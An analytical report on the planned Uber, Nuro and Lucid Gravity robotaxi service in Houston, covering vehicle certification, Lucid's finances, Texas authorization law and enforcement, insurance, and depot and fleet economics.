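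Lucid's "homologation" work will probably not end in a federal approval, so outsiders will have to infer that it is done when Lucid starts delivering finished cars for service. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, attaches a label to each one, and is legally responsible if the label is wrong. NHTSA later buys and tests some models, and it can require a recall. In Europe, by contrast, a government authority must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it.

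Lucid already certifies the Gravity for private buyers, which gives it an advantage, but it has to show that the vehicle still complies with the robotaxi's changes. The roof module, for example, adds weight high on the vehicle. The force used in the roof-strength test depends on the vehicle's weight, and a higher center of gravity can affect the stability-control test. Any lights on the module must not interfere with the legally required lamps. None of this looks especially difficult for an established design, but a late test failure could force Lucid to change a part and repeat the work.

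Installing the equipment on Lucid's own line also keeps legal responsibility simple, because Lucid certifies the complete car. If another company substantially altered a certified Gravity before its first sale, that company might have to certify that the altered car still met the standards.

Because the Gravity robotaxi keeps its steering wheel and pedals, Lucid can certify it in much the same way as the family SUV. NHTSA wrote many of its standards on the assumption that a human would drive. The light-vehicle brake standard, for instance, requires a control that the driver operates by foot. The agency has begun to revise some of these rules, but a company that removes the controls may still need an exemption, and exemptions have traditionally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. That cap doesn't apply to the Gravity robotaxi. The controls also let staff drive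 a car manually when the driving system is off, but they take up some cabin space, and Uber has to make sure that passengers don't interfere with them.

Federal certification provides little evidence of how well the robotaxi drives, because the standards do not include a road test for automated driving systems. A Gravity could meet all of them and still merge unsafely onto the Katy Freeway. But NHTSA can treat dangerous driving by the software as a safety defect and press the companies for a recall. Because the Bay Area and Houston cars will share a design and a driving system, a serious defect in one city could stop the service in both.

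### Lucid's output and cash

Lucid built far more cars than it delivered in early 2026 and then cut production. The third-quarter figures below cover all of Lucid's models and come from Dnistran's *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Cars built | Cars delivered | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
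| First | 5,500 | 3,093 | $282.5 million |
| Second | 4,774 | 3,953 | $405 million |
| Third | 2,954 | 3,806 | $350 million |

Lucid's third-quarter production was its lowest since early 2025, down 38% from the second quarter and 24% from a year earlier. Dnistran attributes the fall mainly to the company's decision in June to cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory while it sold cars it had already built. Deliveries fell about 7% over the year, so demand was weak but did not collapse.

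Lucid's cash position is more worrying. Its cash and cash equivalents fell from $998 million to $700 million in the first three months of 2026, and it used up another $631 million of short-term investments. Since then it has relied on a delayed-draw loan from an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, its main backer. Lucid can borrow in stages, up to a limit of about $2.5 billion. Lucid (2026) reported a draw of $400 million on August 24, after earlier draws of $500 million and $800 million. The three draws total $1.7 billion in less than five months.

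On November 9, Lucid (2026) announced a $1.75 billion increase in its liquidity (cash and similar assets plus money it can still borrow) from an expansion of the same loan. This brought the total to $3.75 billion, which Lucid expects to fund its operations and main investments into the fourth quarter of 2027, 24/7 Wall St. reports. The increase was larger than Lucid's whole stock-market value a few days earlier, about $1.4 billion, which gives an idea of how much the company depends on one backer.

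Lucid's finances may threaten the Houston launch. If the service launches at the end of June, Lucid's money would run out three to six months later, so it will probably need to arrange more financing around the time of the launch. With its shares near $3.50, it would have to issue about 58 million of them to raise $200 million, the amount Uber paid for 24 million shares in April. Lucid is also cutting staff and capital spending while it prepares a factory in Saudi Arabia and a new midsize model. A low-volume vehicle like the robotaxi could be delayed if Lucid runs short of engineers or a supplier starts to ask for payment in advance. Robotaxis also need spare parts, repairs and possibly recalls for years after delivery, which a failing carmaker would struggle to provide.

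Lucid says it slowed the factory on purpose to match production to demand, sell its inventory and free up cash. The robotaxi program is also one of four "must-win" projects that get priority for money and staff, alongside the midsize car, the Saudi factory and a plan to save $1.4 billion in 2026. In November, Lucid reported that it had used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter. Silvio Napoli, who became chief executive during the year, described early but visible progress, according to 24/7 Wall St.

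The figures support the first part of that answer. Lucid delivered 852 more cars than it built in the third quarter, as expected when a company is clearing inventory. The factory also has room for robotaxis. Even at the reduced rate, it built about 227 cars a week. Building 10,000 Gravitys evenly over six years would mean about 32 a week, or 14% of that output. A first Houston fleet of 100 cars would be less than half a week of production, though the line may fit Nuro's equipment more slowly than it builds ordinary cars.

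Lucid used 30% less cash, but it still spent more than it brought in. Its shareholders' equity, the book value left for common stockholders after debts and redeemable preferred stock, was negative $2.1 billion. Cutting inventory also frees up cash only once. Lucid seems unlikely to collapse before mid-2027, because the Saudi fund has kept lending and has a great deal to lose if it stops. But Lucid will probably ask for more money before the end of 2027.

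The midsize car is a separate risk. Lucid plans to launch it in the second half of 2027 and to announce production and launch dates in the first quarter. In August, the company was putting prototypes through durability tests, crash certification and cold-weather tests in New Zealand. The robotaxi version would follow about a year after the consumer launch, so a delay of a few months would not affect the Houston opening. But it would hurt Uber's later expansion, because the midsize car makes up 25,000 of the 35,000 vehicles on order. Whether Lucid announces the dates by the end of March will be a sign of whether that expansion is on track.

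### How many of the cars could go to Houston

The partners' total is 35,000 vehicles, and they hope to reach "dozens" of markets. If dozens means 24 to 36, an even split would give each market between about 970 (35,000 ÷ 36) and 1,460 (35,000 ÷ 24) cars. A thousand robotaxis would be a substantial service in Houston, but there are several reasons not to expect that many in 2027.

Most of the cars will not exist by then. Dividing only the 10,000 Gravitys in the same way gives about 280 to 420 for each market, and Uber has six years to buy all 10,000. If Lucid started in January 2027 and built them at a constant pace, it would have made about 830 by the end of June for the Bay Area, Houston and any other early markets. New production lines usually start slowly, so the real number could be much lower. Some cars built in the 2030s may also replace worn-out robotaxis rather than expand fleets.

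Uber is unlikely to divide the cars evenly among cities. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its managers called autonomous vehicles "physical, regulated systems that have to be deployed market by market". Uber will presumably send more cars to cities where they get plenty of paid trips and the rules allow it to expand. Houston could get more than an even share because it is large and second in line, or far less if the cars cannot use its freeways.

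Uber has declined to say how many vehicles it will run in Houston. A cautious operator would start with a small fleet so that staff could deal with early problems before adding cars. The capacity of the Houston depot will probably predict the size of the local fleet better than any share of the global order.

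## Getting permission to carry passengers without a driver in Texas

State permission is probably the easiest part of the Houston launch. A company needs an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry paying passengers without a driver. The authorization is free and doesn't expire, and TxDMV must grant it to anyone who files a complete application. Nuro has been in the state's register since late May 2026, about a year before the planned opening.

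Since 2017, Texas had let companies run driverless vehicles without state permission. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires commercial services to get permission first. It began as a trucking bill. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) covers only safety equipment for truckers who work as independent contractors, so the House probably added the rules on driverless vehicles when it amended the bill that May. TxDMV and the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, then wrote the detailed rules, and companies have had to comply since May 28, 2026.

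### When a company needs authorization

The requirement applies only when a vehicle carries passengers or goods on a public road, for a commercial purpose, and without a human driver. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* confirms that someone commuting in their own self-driving car would not need authorization.

Nuro's supervised tests in Houston fall outside the requirement because they have a safety operator in the vehicle. The law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. An operator who watches the traffic and is ready to brake seems to fit that definition. TxDMV explains in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that a remote operator cannot be the human driver because they are not in the vehicle, so a company can't avoid the requirement by having someone steer from an office.

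It is less clear whether driverless tests need authorization. An empty car carries neither passengers nor goods, so it arguably doesn't, but a car with an Uber employee in the back seat might. The City of Austin asked TxDMV whether companies new to Texas must have authorization before they test and map the roads. The agency replied that the statute already addressed this and that the answer "depends on the facts". A cautious company would get authorization before removing the operator, especially as authorization is free.

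Running a commercial driverless service without authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. The Texas Penal Code generally caps a company's fine for a Class B misdemeanor at $10,000. Uber could easily afford that, but a criminal conviction would hurt its Houston launch.

Uber could also open in Houston with safety operators in the front seats and take paying riders without driverless authorization, because cars with human drivers are exempt.

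### What the applicant has to state

An applicant signs a written statement that covers six points:

1. The car is capable of obeying Texas traffic and motor vehicle law.
2. It has a recording device, which stores data such as speed and braking for use after a crash.
3. Its driving system complies with federal law, including the safety standards to which Lucid certifies its cars.
4. It can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails.
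5. It has a Texas title and registration.
6. It has liability insurance, or the company insures itself, for at least the amount the law requires.

An official can check a car's title or insurance policy in minutes. The claims that matter most to a passenger, that the car can obey traffic law and stop safely, are much harder to check. They describe what the car is capable of, so a poor driving record would not necessarily make them false. For example, a robotaxi that ran a red light last week may still be capable of obeying the law.

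The company that makes the car or the driving system may sign the statement in the applicant's place. Nuro or Lucid could therefore sign it for cars that a fleet partner runs. The applicant must also certify that the Department of Public Safety has the applicant's plan for emergency crews. The plan covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to move and tow it safely.

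TxDMV then checks the paperwork. If the application meets the requirements, the department "shall approve" it and cannot legally refuse because an official doubts the software. The state does not send anyone to ride in the car, require a driving test or ask for the car's crash history. One member of the public told TxDMV that automated vehicles should have to pass a driving test, and the City of Dallas asked it to require crash records. TxDMV turned down both requests, saying lawmakers had not given it the authority.

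The governor's office also reviewed the application rules, mainly because such rules can keep companies out of a market. Gunnels (2025) approved them for that office in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30* and called the signature requirement a "minimal burden".

Approval seems to be quick. TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) announced on April 21 that companies could apply. Waymo had authorization by May 5, Tesla by May 14, and Avride, another robotaxi developer, by May 21. If another company needed authorization for Houston, it could probably apply as late as spring 2027 and still have it in time for the launch.

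### What Nuro has told emergency crews

The emergency plan contains much more about the service than the six statements do. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (April 2026) covers the Lucid Gravity with Nuro, Lucid and Uber logos on its sides, and describes operations "throughout the Houston area". Without a safety operator, the Gravity drives only on surface streets with posted limits of up to 45 miles an hour, a restriction the partners left out of their announcement. With an operator on board, it may use highways at up to 70.

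California's test permit also sets a 45-mile-an-hour limit, but Texas law does not. The cap in Houston therefore appears to be Nuro's own choice, which makes it better evidence than the California limit of what the company thinks the car is ready to do. Nuro can raise the cap before mid-2027 by changing its software and updating its plan. If it doesn't, the service will stay off Houston's freeways when it launches.

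The plan also rules out autonomous driving in heavy rain, but allows it in light rain and on wet pavement. If heavy rain starts during a trip, the car stops and waits until the weather improves or a remote operator takes control. The plan does not mention flooding or explain how a car would avoid stopping on a street that collects water.

Under the plan, Nuro's own remote operations staff answer the emergency hotline and may be able to move a stopped car remotely if the police ask. When the car detects a police car's lights and siren, it stops, shuts off its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. It stays there until an officer tells Nuro's staff that it can go. After a crash, the car will not try to drive itself, and Nuro sends someone to the scene and has the car towed.

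Some of the plan's technical details are wrong. Nuro lists engine motor oil among the liquids that could leak from the Gravity, though the electric car has no engine. It also describes the electrolyte in the lithium-ion battery as a potassium hydroxide solution. Nickel-metal hydride batteries use that solution, including the one in Nuro's older Prius test cars, which the same document covers. A firefighter would probably still do the right thing, since the main advice is to use water and stay out of the battery pack. But the law requires only that the Department of Public Safety receive a plan, and these mistakes suggest that nobody checked this one closely.

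### Whose name is on the authorization

Nuro almost certainly holds a Texas authorization already, since it has vehicles in the public register and a company can manage its list of vehicles only after TxDMV has approved its application. Quartz (2026) reported that Nuro had 47 vehicles in the register when the first counts came out in late May. In early December, Platform Aeronaut's *United States*, an independent tracker of state records, still showed 47 for Nuro in Texas, along with 53 in California. It has no entry for Uber or Lucid. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise lists an emergency plan from Nuro but none from Uber or Lucid.

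| Company | In the Texas register, early December 2026 | Vehicles | Emergency plan on the state's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Yes | 47 | Yes |
| Uber | No entry | 0 | No |
| Lucid | No entry | 0 | No |

Nuro's two state totals add up to 100, close to the "nearly 100" engineering vehicles the partners counted in June. Houston appears to have about half of the test fleet, since it is the only part of Texas in Nuro's plan. However, some of the 47 could be Priuses, which Nuro also uses in Houston.

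A car listed in the register may not be operating as a robotaxi. According to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's entries, the records do not show where a car will operate or whether it has started to carry passengers. Nuro, for example, had 47 vehicles listed for months while its Houston cars were still driving with safety operators.

Changes in the list are more informative. An applicant must give the vehicle identification number, year, make and model of each car, so it cannot list cars that Lucid has not built yet. It must report each added vehicle within 30 days. Nuro's total has not changed in six months, which suggests that cars for public service have not started to arrive in Texas. A jump in the number of Gravitys in spring 2027, particularly from a new model year, would be a good sign for the launch.

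The authorization could still end up with another company. Nuro's emergency plan names Nuro as the owner of the current cars, but under the 2025 plan, Uber and its fleet partners will own the cars that carry the public. Oro Mobility, a new division of the car-rental company Hertz, is one candidate to run those cars. It will manage robotaxi fleets for Uber, with an early emphasis on the Nuro and Lucid cars, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Truckin' Autonomously Up to Dallas*. Uber has not named a company to run the Houston fleet.

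The law treats the owner and the authorization holder as separate roles, so Uber or its partner can own the cars without having to hold the authorization. Uber's other Texas services suggest that Nuro, as the developer, will hold it. Avride's cars carry Uber riders in Dallas, and Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* shows the authorization in Avride's name. Platform Aeronaut also records Waymo as the authorization holder for its cars in Austin, which Uber began offering in 2025.

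Who holds the authorization matters when the police stop a car. The law treats the driving system as the operator while it is on, but the officer has to issue any ticket to the authorization holder, or to the owner if the car is not running under an authorization. If Nuro remains the holder, it will get the ticket when a Gravity makes an illegal turn, which seems right because Nuro's engineers can correct the behavior. If a fleet partner held the authorization, it would get tickets for software it did not write, and would presumably want Uber or Nuro to repay it.

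### Uber's permit and the insurance

Uber has separate obligations because it arranges the rides. Texas classifies it as a transportation network company, which must hold a permit from the Department of Licensing and Regulation. Uber already needs this permit for its human drivers. The 2025 law lets a permit holder also offer rides in automated cars that it owns or that another company operates for it under contract, so Uber can use a fleet partner's cars in Houston without a new kind of license.

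The ride-hailing rules for a "driver" now also apply to automated cars, except for rules that make sense only for a human. The law also exempts companies that use automated cars from the section on an accessibility pilot program. Uber can still provide wheelchair-accessible robotaxis, but the state has one less way to push it to do so.

For insurance, the law treats the car as a ride-hailing driver, so the minimum coverage in the Texas Insurance Code depends on what the car is doing. While it is logged in to the app and waiting for a request, the policy must cover at least $50,000 for injury to or the death of one person, $100,000 for all the people hurt in a crash, and $25,000 for property damage. During a ride, the minimum rises to $1 million per crash for deaths, injuries and property damage together. An ordinary Texas driver needs only $30,000 per person, $60,000 per crash for injuries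 and deaths, and $25,000 for property damage.

The state minimum of $1 million in insurance is plenty for a dented door or a broken arm, but it may not be enough for a crash that leaves several people with lifelong injuries. The minimum does not limit what a court can award, and victims would have to recover the rest from the companies. Uber can afford that far more easily than Lucid or a small fleet partner, so the contracts between the partners, which are private, could matter a great deal after a bad crash.

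### What Houston can and cannot regulate

Houston has little say over whether the service opens. Texas bars cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation of" an automated vehicle, so Houston cannot require its own robotaxi permit, limit the number of cars or order Nuro to demonstrate its driving to city officials. State ride-hailing law also prevents the city from setting Uber's fares or charging a local license fee. State agencies have somewhat more freedom, but they may not treat automated vehicles worse than other vehicles.

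Austin's comments on the TxDMV rules show what a large city might want. The city asked for data on routes, crashes and local fleet sizes, for a sticker on each car with a link to the emergency plan, and for hands-on training of local crews before cars arrive. It also wanted a contact who could help it keep cars out of an area during an emergency. TxDMV declined to write any of these into its rules because it lacked the authority. A company can still agree to them, and Nuro has an interest in training Houston's firefighters before they have to cut the power in a Gravity.

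Houston can still close a road for a parade or a flood, change a speed limit, mark a curb as a no-stopping zone and ticket a robotaxi that ignores the sign. These rules do not single out automated vehicles. Houston can also collect complaints, as Austin does. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* tells residents to call 911 if a car is creating a danger and to report lesser problems through 311.

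Airports are the largest exception. Houston owns George Bush Intercontinental and William P. Hobby, and state law lets an airport's owner set rules and charge a reasonable fee for ride-hailing trips there. Uber's human drivers already serve both. For a driverless car, the airports' managers would have to decide where it may wait and who moves it if it blocks a terminal curb. Uber could open elsewhere in the city while it works this out. Airport trips may not be worth much to Uber at first anyway, since the Gravity is restricted to slower surface streets.

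### How Texas can take a dangerous car off the road

TxDMV can act against an authorization holder if a car is not in safe operating condition and endangers the public. The car's operation must have caused "serious bodily injury" or be likely to cause it. The Texas Penal Code defines that as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or that causes death, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lengthy loss or impairment of a body part or organ. A sprained neck or a car blocking an intersection for an hour would normally not meet this standard, and TxDMV warns complainants that it is unlikely to act in cases that fall below it.

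The word "likely" gives TxDMV some room to act before anyone is hurt. In March 2026, before enforcement began, a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A head-on crash there could easily kill someone, so TxDMV could reasonably act on a pattern of such errors, but it is less clear that a single error would be enough.

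Even then, before TxDMV can suspend the car, it must send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The law does not set the length of that period, and TxDMV can extend it. If the company certifies in time that it has fixed the problem, and explains how, the case ends. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision, and the following deadlines apply, in calendar days from that decision.

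| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | TxDMV decides to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization |
| 10 | The company asks TxDMV for a review |
| 11 | The decision becomes final if the company has not asked |
| 20 | TxDMV completes its review, and any penalty it upholds takes effect |
| 30 | The company asks for a hearing |
| 40 | TxDMV files the request with the State Office of Administrative Hearings |
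| 80 | The office holds the hearing |

If the hearings office has not held a hearing by day 80, the company automatically gets its authorization back, or the restriction ends. That deadline comes from the statute, which allows 60 days from TxDMV's final determination. On its web page, TxDMV instead counts the 60 days from its filing with the hearings office, which could extend the wait to day 100. If a company challenged the difference, the statute should prevail.

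These deadlines favor the company. Suppose TxDMV found a dangerous fault in the Gravity and gave Nuro two weeks to correct it. If Nuro missed that deadline and asked for a review, the car could legally stay on the road for up to 34 days after the notice. A responsible company would stop the cars long before that, and the risk of a lawsuit would give it another reason to. The police can also deal with a car causing a hazard on the street, and NHTSA can press for a recall.

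TxDMV can act much faster over paperwork. It may suspend an authorization immediately if the holder doesn't update its documents within 30 days of an important change, or doesn't answer a request for current documents within five days. The agency has written that it may use these requests when it suspects a safety problem. But the company can satisfy a request by sending a new signed statement, and TxDMV must then promptly lift any suspension. The agency therefore can't quickly punish a company that replies but keeps running a dangerous car.

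There is little sign of enforcement so far. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced on June 2 that the public could check a company's authorization and file complaints online. By September 1, the agency had published no closed complaints against Waymo, Avride or Tesla. The agency may have had open cases, which those records would not show. It does not appear to have suspended or restricted any robotaxi company since the rules took effect.

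### Who has to report a crash

Texas applies its ordinary crash law to driverless cars. The vehicle, or someone acting for it, has the same duties as a human driver, including stopping at the scene, giving information to the other people involved and getting help for anyone hurt. The Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*, a federal summary of the state's law, notes the duty to notify local authorities or the Department of Public Safety. In practice, a Gravity would stop and Nuro's remote staff would notify them. Police officers must file a report with the state if someone is injured or killed, or if the damage to any one person's property appears to be $1,000 or more.

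TxDMV, which authorizes robotaxis, does not automatically receive these reports and has concluded that it cannot require companies to submit their crash histories. It relies instead on complaints and information from the police.

Federal reporting is more useful to an outsider. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

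The order covers tests with safety operators as well as driverless trips, and NHTSA publishes much of the data. Any reportable crashes involving Nuro's Houston cars should appear in it, but it doesn't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Whether the company's word is enough

Critics object that Texas lets companies certify themselves, and a June 2026 poll suggests that many city residents are uneasy too. Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), which campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed people in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Only 22% in Houston considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 36% in Austin, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Between 80% and 83% wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies, and 72% to 79% supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions.

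FOX 4 did not report how many people took part or how SAVE-US chose them. With 400 people in each city, for example, the margin of error on the Houston figure would be about four points either way, so the gap between Houston and Dallas could be chance. An advocacy group may also word questions in a way that favors its cause. Still, a majority of Houston residents would remain unconvinced even after a generous allowance for both problems, which is a commercial problem for Uber whatever the law requires.

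California requires separate permits for each stage between supervised tests and paid driverless rides. The permits Nuro received there in May 2026 did not cover paid rides (AutoConnectedCar, 2026). In Texas, one authorization covers everything from the first driverless trip to a paid service with a thousand cars. The public can therefore get some idea of a company's progress from its California permits but almost none from a Texas authorization, so Nuro's Texas authorization should not be taken as evidence that the car is ready.

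Supporters of the Texas approach reply that it gives companies clear rules and lets the state step in when something goes wrong. Developers know what to file and don't need a different permit for each city, and officials cannot hold up applications indefinitely. Several industry groups and companies, including Uber's rival Lyft, supported the TxDMV rules. The free-market Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) told state senators in August that three months was too short a time to judge the program, and urged them to make sure the state collects good data, especially on complaints about serious injuries.

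This argument has some merit. A state driving test might catch a car that cannot handle a left turn, but it would reveal very little about rare, deadly crashes. A company that has signed a false statement is also easier to hold to account than one that never had to sign anything. The promise to act afterward is weaker. It depends on the state learning about problems early, but TxDMV cannot demand crash records, nor can it quickly suspend a dangerous car. Texas could require crash and mileage reports without making anyone wait for a permit, which would address much of the criticism with little burden on Nuro.

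Lawmakers can change the rules in the next regular session, which runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. The Senate Committee on Transportation already has instructions to study how companies are using automated vehicles under the 2025 law. Most new Texas laws take effect around the start of September, and a law can take effect sooner only if two-thirds of all members in each chamber vote for it. Senate Bill 2807 got 96 of the 150 votes in the House, four short of that threshold, so it did not take effect until September 1. A stricter law would probably face at least as much opposition, so Uber can expect to open in mid-2027 under the present rules and may have to adapt to new ones a few months later.

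## Running the fleet from a Houston depot

Uber has leased a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston and secured a separate charging site, but it does not appear to have started construction at either. The depot should be large enough for a first fleet of about 100 cars. The schedule is tight, because Uber expects to start work only in early 2027 and wants to carry riders by mid-2027.

### The depot and the charging site

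The depot will have 40 chargers and 15 maintenance bays, according to Axios' *Why Uber is spending big on robotaxi depots and charging infrastructure* (2026). Uber calls the second site a pit stop. Gizmodo explains that Uber's depots handle cleaning, maintenance, inspections and charging, while its pit stops are conveniently located charging stations that keep cars on the road longer. The June announcement gave no address for either site and no charger count for the pit stop. AV Fleet Tech (2026), an industry newsletter, puts the pit stop downtown, but neither Axios nor the companies' release mentions that.

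Uber has not given an opening date, but TTNews and AV Fleet Tech both report that construction will begin in early 2027. Similar projects in Texas suggest that the work will take four or five months. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records list a $3.8 million conversion of a 60,000-square-foot Dallas building into a self-driving taxi depot, planned for February 2 to July 2, 2026. The department's *Austin Zoox Fleet Ops Depot* (2025) lists planned dates of April 24 to August 18, 2025, for a smaller depot in Austin. Builders often finish later than planned. If Uber starts between early January and late March and takes four or five months, it will finish between early May and late August.

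The electrical work could take longer than constructing the building. The Dallas plan calls for Level 2 chargers, the slower type many people install at home, but Uber wants fast chargers. AV Fleet Tech puts the depot's demand at more than 4 megawatts. Brett Hauser, chief executive of the depot builder Voltera, says in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) that a robotaxi depot needs 4 to 12 megawatts, which is "hard to find in an urban core". Uber's site is at the low end of that range, but the local utility still has to connect it. If a transformer arrives late, the building could be finished before Uber can charge cars there.

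A late depot might not stop the launch. Nuro's test cars already run around the clock in Houston, so the company must have somewhere to park and charge them. Uber could start service with a few dozen cars from that base and move them to the depot later, though it would have trouble adding many more until then.

Uber's depot should appear in the state's construction register before work starts. Zoox registered its Austin project about six weeks before the planned start, and the department's *Tesla Center* (2026) shows that Tesla registered a Houston robotaxi building five weeks ahead. There does not seem to be an entry for Uber's depot yet, but that is no cause for concern in early December, and a landlord could file it under another name. If there is still no entry or building work at the end of March, the depot will probably not be ready by June 30.

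### A robotaxi's day

A car's day should begin with an inspection at the depot. Staff clean the windows over the cameras and lidar and look for damage, and the driving system checks that every sensor works. If someone has knocked a camera out of alignment while washing the roof, a technician has to recalibrate it before the car goes out.

Uber's app then matches the car with riders. Uber can leave the route and refueling to a human driver, but before it assigns a trip to a Gravity, it has to know that both ends of the trip are inside the service area, that Nuro's system can drive a route between them, and that the battery will last for the ride and the drive to a charger afterward. Between trips, Uber can send the car to wait wherever it expects the next request.

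Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors on the company's August call that robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. This is a useful benchmark for Houston, but it comes from other developers' cars in other cities. He also conceded that self-driving cars are currently somewhat slower than human drivers, which limits how many trips they can make a day.

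When the battery runs low, the car drives to the depot or the pit stop. It cannot plug itself into an ordinary charger, so Uber needs an attendant at the pit stop as well as at the depot, unless it installs robotic charging equipment. The attendant can also pick up litter and look for forgotten phones. More thorough cleaning and repairs make most sense late at night, when fewer people want rides.

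If a car gets stuck on the street, Nuro's remote staff try to guide it out. If that fails, a worker has to go and get it. Because the Gravity has a steering wheel, the worker can drive it away without waiting for a tow truck, as long as it is undamaged.

The partners have assigned only some of these jobs publicly.

| Task | Company responsible |
|---|---|
| Matching riders with cars | Uber |
| Driving | Nuro, through its driving system |
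| Remote assistance and the emergency hotline | Nuro, under its current emergency plan |
| Help with fares and lost property | Probably Uber |
| Charging, cleaning and routine repairs | Uber and a fleet partner |
| Realigning sensors | Not announced; probably depot staff with Nuro's tools |
| Collecting a stranded car | Nuro after crashes at present; not announced for the public service |
| Repairs under the vehicle warranty | Probably Lucid |

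Uber probably intends to control the building and the power supply and hire another company to provide much of the labor. Uber, Nuro, and Lucid wrote that Uber "and its fleet partners" would manage the daily work. AV Fleet Tech interprets the Houston plan as a decision to run the fleet in-house through Uber Autonomous Solutions, a unit Uber launched in February 2026, but that probably goes too far. Uber does not appear to have named its Houston fleet partner yet, though Hertz's Oro Mobility remains an obvious candidate.

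The company that runs the Houston depot will need a lot of workers. Avomo manages about 400 self-driving cars in Austin and Atlanta with more than 200 specialists, or about one for every two cars, according to AV Fleet Tech. At that ratio, a Houston fleet of 100 would need about 50. A new operation usually needs more staff per car, and they need training before paid rides begin. Job ads for depot technicians in Houston by early spring would be a good sign for the launch, even if Uber still hadn't named the employer.

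### Who pays when a car is idle

S&P Global (2026) describes Uber's current approach to robotaxis as a "hybrid asset model", in which Uber still connects riders with other companies' technology and also invests in some of the vehicles and infrastructure. In Houston, Uber could own all, some or none of the cars, because the release mentions ownership by both Uber and its fleet partners.

Idle time raises the cost per trip for whoever owns the cars. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said Lucid's car would cost around $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 spread over five years, the car costs about $41 a day before interest, insurance or repairs. That is $1.64 a trip at 25 trips a day, or $4.11 at ten.

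Depot labor may well cost more than the car. If each worker costs $60,000 a year and looks after two cars, staffing adds about $82 per car per day, or $3.29 a trip at 25 trips a day. If each worker could look after three cars instead, the operator would save $27 per car per day, about two-thirds of the daily cost of the car itself.

If Uber owns the fleet, it bears the purchase price, depreciation and the cost of slow days, and it pays its partner a fee to run the cars. It can also move the cars to another city or cut fares to fill them. If the partner owns the fleet, the partner bears those costs and will want a larger share of each fare or a guaranteed minimum payment. A guarantee would put much of the risk of idle cars back on Uber. Responsibility for repairs is harder to assign in advance, since a different company might have to pay for a worn tire, a faulty Lucid part or a crash caused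 by Nuro's software. The partners have not published the terms for Houston.

Uber wants outside investors to help pay for its fleets, but they may be slow to commit. John Casesa, an investment banker at Guggenheim Securities, told Axios in April that more capital was available than companies to invest in, but that investors wanted to see profitable business models first. Uber will therefore probably carry much of the financial risk of the first Houston fleet, directly or through guarantees.

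In February, Uber announced more than $100 million for charging hubs, starting in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Dallas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Will Spend $100 Million to Build Robotaxi Charging Stations* (2026). The money covers site development, equipment and grid connections. Houston was not on that initial list, and Uber has not published a budget for it. Samarth Kejriwal, who runs Uber's autonomous fleet operations, told Axios that such investments would "bring down cost per mile". Uber avoids paying another company's profit margin on the depot, but it still owes rent if the launch is late.

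Human drivers let Uber keep the robotaxi fleet small and busy. Suppose a part of Houston produces 60 ride requests an hour on an ordinary afternoon and 240 when a concert ends. If a car completes two trips an hour, a service with only robotaxis needs 30 of them in the afternoon and 120 after the concert, and 90 of those would get few trips for most of the week. Uber could instead run 30 or 40 robotaxis and offer the remaining trips to human drivers.

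TTNews says Uber is betting on becoming the main platform for both robotaxi and human-driven rides, though Uber does not seem to have explained how it will divide Houston's trips between them. The arrangement also depends on drivers being available at peak hours. If robotaxis take most of the steady daytime work, some drivers may leave rather than work only a few busy hours.

### How many cars the depot can support

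A parked car takes up about 300 to 350 square feet, including aisle space. If Uber used the whole 50,000-square-foot depot for parking, it would hold 143 to 167 cars. If each of the 15 planned maintenance bays takes 700 square feet with its tools, and offices, parts and cleaning take another 5,000 in total, 34,500 square feet remain, enough for 99 to 115 cars.

Charging sets a looser limit. If a robotaxi makes 25 trips a day, each with 5 miles carrying a passenger and 3 miles empty, it drives 200 miles. At an assumed 2.5 miles per kilowatt-hour, which allows for air conditioning and the onboard computers, it uses 80 kilowatt-hours, or two-thirds of an assumed 120-kilowatt-hour battery. Four megawatts shared among 40 chargers gives each one 100 kilowatts, so replacing that energy takes 48 minutes. Each car needs about an hour, including the time to move it and plug it in.

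At that pace, the depot could charge 115 cars in about three hours overnight. If the chargers were in use for three-quarters of an eight-hour night, they could charge 240 cars (40 × 8 × 0.75). Daytime charging and the pit stop would raise the total.

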